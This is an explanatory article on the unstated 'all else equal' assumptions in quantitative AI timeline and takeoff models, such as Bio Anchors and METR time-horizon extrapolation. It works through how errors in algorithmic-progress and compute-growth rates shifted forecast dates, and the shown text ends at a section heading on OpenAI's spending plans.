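# Hidden "all else equal" assumptions in AI timeline, takeoff and risk models

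## How AI forecasting models work and what they hold fixed

Researchers who forecast advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly produce three kinds of estimate. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level of capability, such as the ability to do any cognitive task as well as a human professional, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from a first high level of capability to a far higher one. A risk estimate is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually by a given date. These estimates depend on each other. For example, estimating the risk by 2035 requires a view on whether very capable AI will exist by then, and on how long people would have to react between the first alarming systems and the dangerous ones.

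Many of these numbers come from quantitative models that vary a few quantities and hold the rest fixed. Economists call this a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") assumption, a condition, stated or not, that other relevant factors stay the same or do not interfere. A held-fixed factor is anything a modeller freezes at one value, extends at a constant rate or leaves out. In AI forecasting, these are usually the pace of algorithmic research, the supply of chips, power and money, the absence of regulation, and the amount of effort that goes into safety. Every modeller has to hold some factors fixed, but this causes problems when readers mistake a date that depends on those assumptions for a prediction about the actual world.

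### The main models

Most later work builds on Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), known as Bio Anchors. It used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept this basic structure and added a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research that leads to better AI. This version is known as the Full Takeoff Model, and the research institute Epoch AI coded it and built a web playground where readers can change its parameters. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes similar mechanisms in a model of the whole economy, so that growth from automation pays for more AI.

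A simpler method extrapolates from observed performance. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems largely on software tasks, tracks their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches the length they think matters. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines the two methods, using METR's trend to measure progress and modelling the computation and research labour behind it.

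*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, covers "compute-centric" models alongside other ways to forecast a date, including expert surveys, prediction markets and scenario exercises. Survey respondents also hold things fixed, but only in their heads, so nobody can inspect those assumptions the way they can inspect the parts of a model.

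### Gap divided by growth

The models share a calculation of effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Engineers count computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In an example from Davidson's report, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one FLOP with 2025 software may do the work of ten with 2020 software. Because these quantities are huge and grow by multiplication, forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

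The time to a milestone is then

*T* = *G* / *g*, where *G* = log₁₀(*R* / *N*).

*T* is the number of years until the milestone. *R* is the effective compute that the milestone requires, and *N* is the effective compute of the largest training run now, in the same units. *G* is the gap between *R* and *N* in orders of magnitude, and *g* is the number of orders of magnitude that developers gain per year. *g* is the sum of growth in training spending, growth in computation per dollar, and algorithmic progress, each in orders of magnitude per year.

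Bio Anchors is a good worked example. GPT-3, the largest system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Epoch AI's visual guide to the report gives Cotra's growth rates: algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years after 2025. Taking 2.5 years for efficiency, efficiency and price each add 0.12 orders of magnitude a year and spending adds 0.15, so *g* is about 0.39, or growth of roughly 2.5-fold a year. Cotra weighted several candidate values for the requirement *R*, the "anchors" of the title. Dividing each gap by 0.39 gives the last two columns.

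| Anchor | Weight | FLOP required (2020 algorithms) | Gap *G* | Years *T* | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ | 5 | 13 | 2033 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 15% | 10³² | 9 | 23 | 2043 |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ | 10 | 26 | 2046 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 11.5 | 29 | 2049 |
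| Brain-sized network, feedback over weeks to years | 20% | 10³⁷ | 14 | 36 | 2056 |
| Evolution: everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 18 | 46 | 2066 |

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. The weights, added from the top row down, reach 50% in the 2049 row, and Cotra's published median was 2050. The match makes this calculation look slightly better than it is, because Cotra also expected a burst of spending before 2025, capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output, and assumed that the fall in prices would level off after six orders of magnitude. Still, simple division accounts for most of the headline result.

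At *g* = 0.39, an extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds about two and a half years, which is surprisingly little given how much of the argument about Bio Anchors concerned comparisons with brains and nematodes. Changing *g*, the denominator, rescales every row at once. With tenfold growth a year, the 2049 row moves to 2031, and Astral Codex Ten puts actual growth since 2020 at about 10.7-fold a year. Redoing the table this way is a small sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or structure change.

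Takeoff is calculated the same way, but over a smaller gap in effective compute. Davidson measures it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In the companion post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson's best guess is that the gap is a factor of 10,000. Effective compute probably grows more than fivefold a year during that period and could grow a hundredfold. The gap would take 5.7 years to close at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth.

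Unlike Cotra's growth rates, which followed preset paths, Davidson's respond to events. Spending accelerates as AGI comes near, AI takes over research tasks, and *g* climbs. A running total then replaces the division, adding up each year's gain until the sum reaches *G*. If *g* keeps rising through better software alone, there is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at a rising rate without more computing hardware. This improves on a straight line, but the model still holds fixed the factors that determine how growth rates change. In Epoch AI's version, the growth rate of software efficiency depends on research spending and on how fast good ideas run out, and constants set the strength of both effects.

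Forecasters who use time horizons count the doublings between the length of task AI systems can do now and the length a milestone requires. Suppose systems can do one-hour tasks and the milestone requires a working month, about 167 hours. The gap is 7.4 doublings, which would take 3.7 years at one doubling every six months. The AI Futures Project uses the horizon curve to set *R* for the milestone it calls Automated Coder, at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. It then simulates progress from there to Superhuman AI Researcher, at which AI can do all AI research without humans.

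### Two meanings of "all else equal"

The phrase "all else equal", or *ceteris paribus*, is older than AI forecasting and vaguer than it looks. In the nineteenth century, the economist Alfred Marshall described temporarily putting inconvenient causes in "a pound called Caeteris Paribus", like stray animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), which quotes Marshall, follows the philosopher Gerhard Schurz in distinguishing two meanings of the phrase.

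A comparative clause requires the other factors to be the same in the cases compared, whatever their values. For example, "Other things equal, a driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to crash" compares two drivers, or one driver on two evenings. The road can be wet or dry, as long as it is the same in both cases.

An exclusive "all else equal" clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. For example, "other things equal, planets move in ellipses" holds only if the sun exerts the only sizeable force on the planet. A second force would spoil the ellipse even if it never changed. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright suggested reading such clauses as "other things being right".

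AI research includes both comparative claims and forecasts. "Other things equal, more training computation gives a more capable system" is a comparative claim, and a laboratory can test it by training a large and a small model on the same data with the same methods. "Time horizons will keep doubling every six months" is a forecast about a single course of events, which nobody can rerun with a control group.

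Extrapolating a trend assumes that its drivers will keep growing as they did and that nothing new will interfere. This is an exclusive clause, not a comparative one that holds everything else at its current level. While the trend formed, companies were buying more chips each year, hiring more researchers and spending more money. If all of that stayed at today's level, the curve would very probably bend.

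The list of factors that could disrupt a trend is open-ended. Philosophers call an "all else equal" clause definite if it names the disturbing factors and indefinite if it covers them all without naming them. The standard indefinite example is that birds can fly (except penguins, ostriches, birds with broken wings, birds in oil slicks and so on). Such a generalisation is false without the clause, but adding it risks reducing the generalisation to the claim that something happens unless it doesn't. A forecaster whose trend breaks can always reply that something interfered, so no outcome can show that the forecast was wrong unless the forecaster said beforehand what would count as interference.

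The excluded disturbances could make progress faster or slower than forecast. The AI Futures Project lists several factors that a plain extrapolation of METR's curve leaves out. Limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy could slow the trend. Automated AI research could speed it up, and the doublings might get easier on their own as tasks get longer. A forecast with an exclusive clause therefore can't be treated as a lower or upper bound until someone has examined the exclusions.

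### Four ways to hold a factor fixed

The crudest way to hold a factor fixed is to give it one constant value. GATE uses a single number for how far AI labour can substitute for human labour throughout the simulation, though Epoch AI expects the real relationship to be more complex and to change over time. GATE also fixes the list of tasks in its economy, so no new kinds of work appear as AI takes over the old ones.

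Modellers can also assume that a factor grows at a constant rate, as Cotra did with algorithmic efficiency. This assumption is easier to miss, because the factor grows and so looks as if someone had modelled it, even though its growth rate is held fixed.

A model can also leave a factor out, but the omission still implies a value for it. GATE has no term for training data, and Epoch AI warns that this could make the model's automation dates too early if data runs short. The AI Futures Project's model also lacks a data variable, and the group says this amounts to assuming that data improves in step with algorithms.

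The wording of a question can also exclude a factor before any modelling begins. Davidson's best guess is that the step from AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) takes less than a year "absent humanity choosing to go slower". That phrase excludes deliberate slowdowns, meaning delays that governments or companies choose rather than delays forced on them by technical or economic limits. Cotra excluded deliberate slowdowns less visibly, by asking in which year the computation for a transformative model might become attainable for an AI project. A government ban on every training run of that size would not make the forecast wrong.

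Davidson states his condition in the same sentence as the number, so anyone who quotes the sentence also quotes the condition. The result is a conditional forecast, which says what happens if a named condition holds. A condition is hidden if a reader of the headline figure can't see it, either because it is in a limitations chapter or because the author never noticed it. A stated condition can become hidden when others repeat the figure. Cotra's report is open about asking when transformative AI will be attainable, but Karnofsky's summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, leaves out "attainable" and gives the conclusions as a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

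In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky observes that the biological anchors method estimates when there will be enough computation and treats that as the date of transformative AI. It ignores factors that are "identifiable today and almost certain to be significant", such as the difficulty of setting up training for some crucial tasks. Karnofsky therefore suggests using the model to set bounds, by judging which probabilities would be hard to defend. That seems right, but a bound drawn from a conditional model depends on the same conditions as the model, so a long enough slowdown would invalidate it too.

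### From a conditional figure to an unconditional one

The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Bio Anchors was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer hardware, would continue indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten replied that this was one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that a model can be useful given its assumptions. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a meteor and a failure of Moore's Law are omissions of very different sizes. How much a reader should worry about an exclusion depends on its size, which can be calculated with a formula.

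Let *M* be the event that AI reaches some milestone by 2030, and *S* the event that a deliberate slowdown comes first. Then

P(*M*) = P(*M* | no *S*) × P(no *S*) + P(*M* | *S*) × P(*S*).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the milestone has a 70% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The unconditional probability is then 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.55, or 55%. A reader who takes 70% as the unconditional probability is 15 points too high. This error equals the chance of a slowdown (30%) times the difference a slowdown makes (50 points). A meteor strike would make an enormous difference but has almost no chance of happening by 2030, so the product is about zero and a forecast doesn't need to mention it. With more than two scenarios, the unconditional probability is the sum of each scenario's probability times the chance of the milestone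 in that scenario.

Two forecasters who publish 70% and 55% may therefore agree about everything, if one reported the conditional figure and the other the mixture. Forecasters can also publish the same number and disagree. Someone who gives the milestone a 90% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and who thinks a slowdown has a 50% chance, also arrives at 55%, but disagrees with the first forecaster at 55% about nearly everything a government would want to know. Because officials can learn little from a single probability about whether a given decision would change it, Sarma and colleagues ask for forecasts built around conditional questions, such as how timelines change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

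A model that leaves out slowdowns estimates the chance of reaching the milestone in a world where slowdowns never happen. This can differ from the chance the formula needs, which is the chance in those futures where a slowdown could have happened but didn't. Imagine 100 possible futures, 70 of which would reach the milestone by 2030 if no slowdown occurred. Slowdowns happen in 30 futures and, as an extreme case, all 30 are among the fast ones, because fast progress frightens governments. Of the other 70 futures, only 40, or 57%, reach the milestone. If a fifth of the slowed futures still reach it, the total is 46%, whereas putting the model's 70% into the formula would give 55%.

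Few forecasters write any of this out. Those who go beyond the model at all usually publish an all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts the model's output for what the model leaves out. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved the median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. Lifland adjusted the takeoff forecast toward faster progress, raising the chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because the model does not include automation of chip production or the wider economy. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo could not immediately tell whether to make the same model's timelines shorter or longer.

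## Algorithmic progress treated as a steady trend

Algorithmic progress is the hardest to measure of the terms that add up to *g*, the yearly growth in effective compute. Spending and chip prices are recorded, but forecasters have to infer how much less computation a given result needs each year from a limited number of trained systems. Many then assume the rate will stay constant. Cotra did this in Bio Anchors with a rate that was far too low, which made the forecast late by most of a decade.

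### Where Cotra's rate came from

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a study of image-recognition programs. Hernandez and Brown took six programs from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the 2012 program that helped to start the deep learning boom. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed therefore halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 1.7-fold a year.

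Cotra thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI. Image recognition is a narrow task with a clear benchmark, and large groups of researchers could work directly on improving the score. No transformative model existed to work on directly, so any efficiency gains would have to carry over from work on other systems. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Cotra therefore assumed that compute requirements would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor (a gain of about 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year). Cotra also capped total algorithmic improvement at between two orders of magnitude, for the Lifetime anchor, and five, for the Evolution anchor, reasoning that there is less room to reduce a requirement that is already low.

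These arguments were reasonable, but Cotra wrote in the report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Cotra had thought less about this component than about the other three: the computation required in 2020, the price of computation, and spending. Cotra expected many readers to change the assumption.

Asking more people would not necessarily have improved Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Its question about algorithms also concerned efficiency at image recognition, so the answers had the same weakness as Cotra's main source. Hadshar and the institute later put the superforecasters' figures for algorithms, prices and spending into Cotra's model, which gave a 35% chance of having enough computation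 for transformative AI by 2070. Cotra's own figures gave about 46% by 2050.

### What the error did to the date

In 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten revisited Bio Anchors using Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020, which John Crox had used in a 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5-fold growth calculated earlier from Cotra's long-run rates, probably because it includes the burst of spending that Cotra expected before 2025.) Both forecast spending and chip prices well but ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed would be 1.3-fold a year but was about threefold.

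The table shows the gap divided by the growth rate, as before. The gap here is twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's anchors.

| Rates used | Training computation, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Computation corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 17.9 |
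| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 11.7 |

With 2020 as the starting year, the full correction moves the date from 2041 to 2031, and the algorithmic rate accounts for most of that change. Cotra's decision to slow the measured rate explains less than half of the algorithmic rate's contribution. If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.7-fold a year unchanged, the gap would still have taken 18 years to close. The larger problem was the choice of task. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

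Cotra also limited total algorithmic improvement, allowing three orders of magnitude of savings for the anchor with the most weight. At threefold a year, developers would use those up in a little over six years, by 2026, and computation alone would have to cover the remaining nine orders of magnitude. If the limit is a hard stop, correcting both growth rates but keeping the limit would give about 16 years, compared with 11.7 without it.

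Crox also put the new rates into the Full Takeoff Model and cut the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, judging that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Together, these changes moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to about 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes the whole shift to Epoch AI's numbers, but the new growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. The re-run confirms that growth rates matter a great deal, but its agreement with today's forecasts of about 2030 also depends on Crox's judgement of how much research AI could do in 2024.

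### How the early criticisms have held up

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, came closest to identifying the problem in advance. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn objected that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single static values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation instead of probability distributions that change over time. Hobbhahn also thought that algorithms were improving faster, with a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years. That change, new weights on the anchors and a few other adjustments moved the median from about 2052 to 2036.

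Hobbhahn was right about the direction, but progress was faster than he proposed. A threefold gain each year is a halving time of 7.6 months, while even his "aggressive" version used 12 to 16 months. A distribution over rates of progress would have helped only if it had put substantial weight on rates faster than those Cotra and Hobbhahn proposed. For example, a one-in-three chance of threefold annual progress would have put a third of the probability on closing the gap in about 13 years. Bio Anchors as published gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. By December 2023, Hobbhahn's own median had moved to 2030 or earlier.

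Nostalgebraist was wrong to focus on Moore's Law, since the industry seems on course to reach AGI before Moore's Law gives out. But nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms deserved even less trust. Alexander concedes the general point that a model with many parts can depend on one or two that are guesses. The choice of anchors mattered little, since the model's estimates barely change if only the middle anchor is kept. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown this at the time.

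Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the method itself. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, and compared this to aeroplanes, which no amount of money could have built in 1900 but which people could build in 1920. A yearly rate of improvement cannot represent such a change. Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Bio Anchors was a tool for informing timelines, not a complete estimate. This is a fair defence against the charge that the model leaves things out, but it does not justify a wrong value for something the model includes.

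Alexander concludes that no paradigm shift of this kind had happened by early 2026. The one notable break since Cotra wrote came in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Alexander considers it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, and the available figures support that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) cites an estimate that early reasoning models gave roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some benchmarks. That is one order of magnitude, or about a year of growth at the corrected rate.

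Yudkowsky also made an argument that did not depend on which route would work. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, so AI would arrive early either way. Existing methods turned out to be fast enough, and he seems to have been right that Cotra's date was too late.

### Whether threefold a year is a constant

The calculation fits the years since 2020 if progress is threefold a year rather than 1.3-fold. Extending the new rate in the same way would repeat Cotra's mistake. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for which Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho guessed that the rate is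 tenfold, with an 80% interval of two- to 50-fold, when later stages of training such as reasoning are included.

Ho attributes the wide intervals to weaknesses in the assumptions and data. The 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of the resulting bias, the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the estimate. Public data on the later stages of training are too sparse to establish any trend.

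A newer method shows how much depends on a single quantity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare systems that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

In the equation *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training computation, *k* is how much capability rises for each unit increase in ln *F*, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b* / *k*).

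Estimating *k* required models of different sizes built to the same recipe, and only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, qualified. The average *k* was 0.168 and Δ*b* was 0.297, which gives a sixfold gain a year. But *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, so small differences in it change the result a lot. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain, and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no progress to 50-fold.

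The pace may also have changed during the period. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which frontier capability rose almost twice as fast. They treat this only as a reason to investigate further, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

Much higher estimates usually measure something else, such as how quickly developers cut the computation needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Scher (2025) estimated this rate in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. For each level of an index of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the computation used to reach that level. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The slopes for individual levels ranged from twofold to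 30,000-fold, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from two to 200.

Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, which only works once the large one exists. Scher's figure is therefore useful for estimating how soon a dangerous capability will become cheap, but it doesn't belong in a forecast of when AI will first reach it.

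Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) examines three estimates of three- to fourfold progress a year that seemed to confirm each other. Two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one, and Byrnes argues that each has a different explanation.

### How much of it is data

"Algorithmic progress" in these estimates is the improvement that remains after researchers account for computation. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued that the name is misleading because most of this remainder comes from better training data. Over the past few years, developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily and often generate with other models.

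Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They trained small models using different combinations of publicly known model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by 3.7. Multiplied together, these come to 44, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair. Efficiency therefore grew 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate in the corrected Bio Anchors calculation.

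The split matters for a forecast because the two sources can run out at different times. Most of Patel and Han's datasets were selected from the same web scrape, and a fixed stock of text can't be improved indefinitely by filtering. Synthetic data might replace it, but they did not test this. They also doubt that their result holds for full-size models, because a small model can learn only part of its training text, whereas a large one has room for text of mixed quality.

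*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found a similar rate in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. With data and model size held fixed, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, and allowing for better data raised this to about 2.2-fold. Gundlach is less convinced that the data themselves improved so much. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, the 2019 model that set the contest's baseline, on the same text many times over, and a larger collection used once would have been far more efficient even at the same quality.

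### Savings that grow with scale

These experiments used small models and found slower progress than the studies of large commercial models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to reproduce the 2024 study's estimate of a 22,000-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed the period's main inventions one at a time, and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most inventions saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate savings gives a 21.7-fold gain, but all the inventions together achieved only 7.9-fold.

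They then trained models at a range of sizes and found one change that behaved differently, because its saving in computation grew with scale. This was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and underlies nearly all current language models. The Transformer needed about eight times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, the saving is 352-fold. A second change, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data, adds a 3.7-fold saving at that scale. All the changes combined give a 3,360-fold saving, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two account for 88% of it in orders of magnitude.

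A little algebra shows why such a saving grows. Suppose that the old design's error falls in proportion to *F*^(−α) as training computation *F* increases, and the new design's error falls in proportion to *F*^(−β), where β is larger. Leaving out constants, the new design matches the old one with only *F*^(α/β), so

saving = *F* / *F*^(α/β) = *F*^(1 − α/β).

The exponent is positive, so the saving increases whenever developers train with more computation, even if nobody has a new idea after the switch. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers that differ only in training computation. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. They assume that training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies an exponent of about 0.35. Each tenfold increase in computation then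 brings a further 2.2-fold saving, which a forecaster would record as algorithmic progress.

This gives Yudkowsky's objection more support than the record since 2020 does. By this estimate, a single design change produced 72% of the measured gains, and the trend looked smooth because companies were increasing computation smoothly. Extending the trend would then assume either that the Transformer's advantage keeps widening or that another equally important idea arrives in time to sustain the trend.

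Epoch AI takes the result seriously but notes that it extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the 2023 figures are for models trained with more than 100,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if tuned as carefully as Transformers. Their experiments also leave out improvements in data and in the later stages of training. AI grew more capable during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and savings that depend on increasing scale can't explain that. Part of measured progress probably depends on scale, but nobody knows how much.

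The next table uses several of these estimates as if each were constant. Training computation grows 3.6-fold a year throughout, and the gap is again twelve orders of magnitude.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Recipes and data, small models | 1.57× | 16 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main inventions, extended to 2023 scale | 2.1× | 14 |
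| 2024 study | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores | 6× | 9 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× | 8 |

The spread of eight years is nearly as large as the correction to Bio Anchors. The table still understates the problem, because it assumes that training computation and algorithms improve independently. If growth in computation, counted in orders of magnitude, falls by half while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the gap takes about 16 years to close. If all algorithmic progress instead comes from savings that grow with scale, it slows by half too, and the gap takes 23 years. Researchers also need computation to test new ideas, so a shortage could slow algorithmic progress even where the savings do not depend on scale.

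## Chips, power and money treated as given

Forecasts that only extend METR's time-horizon trend do not include compute as a variable. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while AI companies' total compute also grew exponentially. If growth in compute drove the trend, anyone who extends it is assuming that compute will keep growing at the same rate.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much AI progress depends on continued growth in compute. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. The slowdown implied by OpenAI's own spending plans would delay some milestones by years.

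### From compute growth to horizon growth

Let *H* be the time horizon, *F* the computation used in training, and *A* the efficiency of algorithms, so that *A* × *F* is effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues first assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

*H* = *f*(*A* × *F*).

Write *r*(*X*) for the growth rate of any quantity *X*, in orders of magnitude per year. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so effective compute grows at *r*(*F*) + *r*(*A*). If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by *s*%, then

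*r*(*H*) = *s* × [*r*(*F*) + *r*(*A*)].

So far *s* could change as systems improve.

They then need an account of where better algorithms come from. They borrow a standard economic model of research and give it a single input, *E*, the computation that developers spend on experiments:

*r*(*A*) ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β.

The constants λ and β are both positive. More experiments speed up progress, and a higher *A* slows it down, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Suppose *E* grows steadily. If *A* lags behind, the fraction rises and algorithms improve faster. If *A* runs ahead, the fraction falls and they improve more slowly. The rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means λ × *r*(*E*) = β × *r*(*A*), or

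*r*(*A*) = (λ/β) × *r*(*E*).

With computation growing as fast as it has been, half of any adjustment to this rate takes only months.

Finally, they assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's total research compute, *K*. All three then grow at the same rate, and substituting into the equation for *r*(*H*) gives

*r*(*H*) = *s* × (1 + λ/β) × *r*(*K*).

Both *r*(*H*) and *r*(*K*) were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so *s* must have been constant too. If *s* stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

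Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at about 0.454 and take λ/β as about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. The product *s*(1 + λ/β) is then 0.885, so a tenfold increase in research compute lengthens the horizon about 7.7-fold, or nearly three doublings. Almost half of that effect (in orders of magnitude) comes from algorithms that larger experiments let researchers find. A modeller who assumes slower growth in compute but leaves algorithmic progress at threefold a year would miss almost half of the resulting slowdown in horizon growth.

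Leaving out researchers made little difference while they were human. When Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the equation, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Testing the constant

The result holds only if *s* stays constant, which can be checked now. Models in the same family share their algorithms, so *A* is fixed within each family. If *s* is constant, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for each family, with the same slope for all families.

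Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes with nearly the same recipe. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks, which gave them 30 data points. After giving each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, they found that a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so larger models had less data relative to their size. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

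The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. A curve that bends downwards fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, a compute slowdown delays capability gains more, because each gain needs more compute than the last.

The test also doesn't address the second assumption. It compares models with identical algorithms, so it can't show whether more experiments lead to better algorithms, and that link supplies almost half of the result. The framework does imply algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold figure from Epoch AI's 2024 study, which is the nearest thing to a check. But the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so agreement was easy to achieve.

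### What OpenAI's spending plans imply

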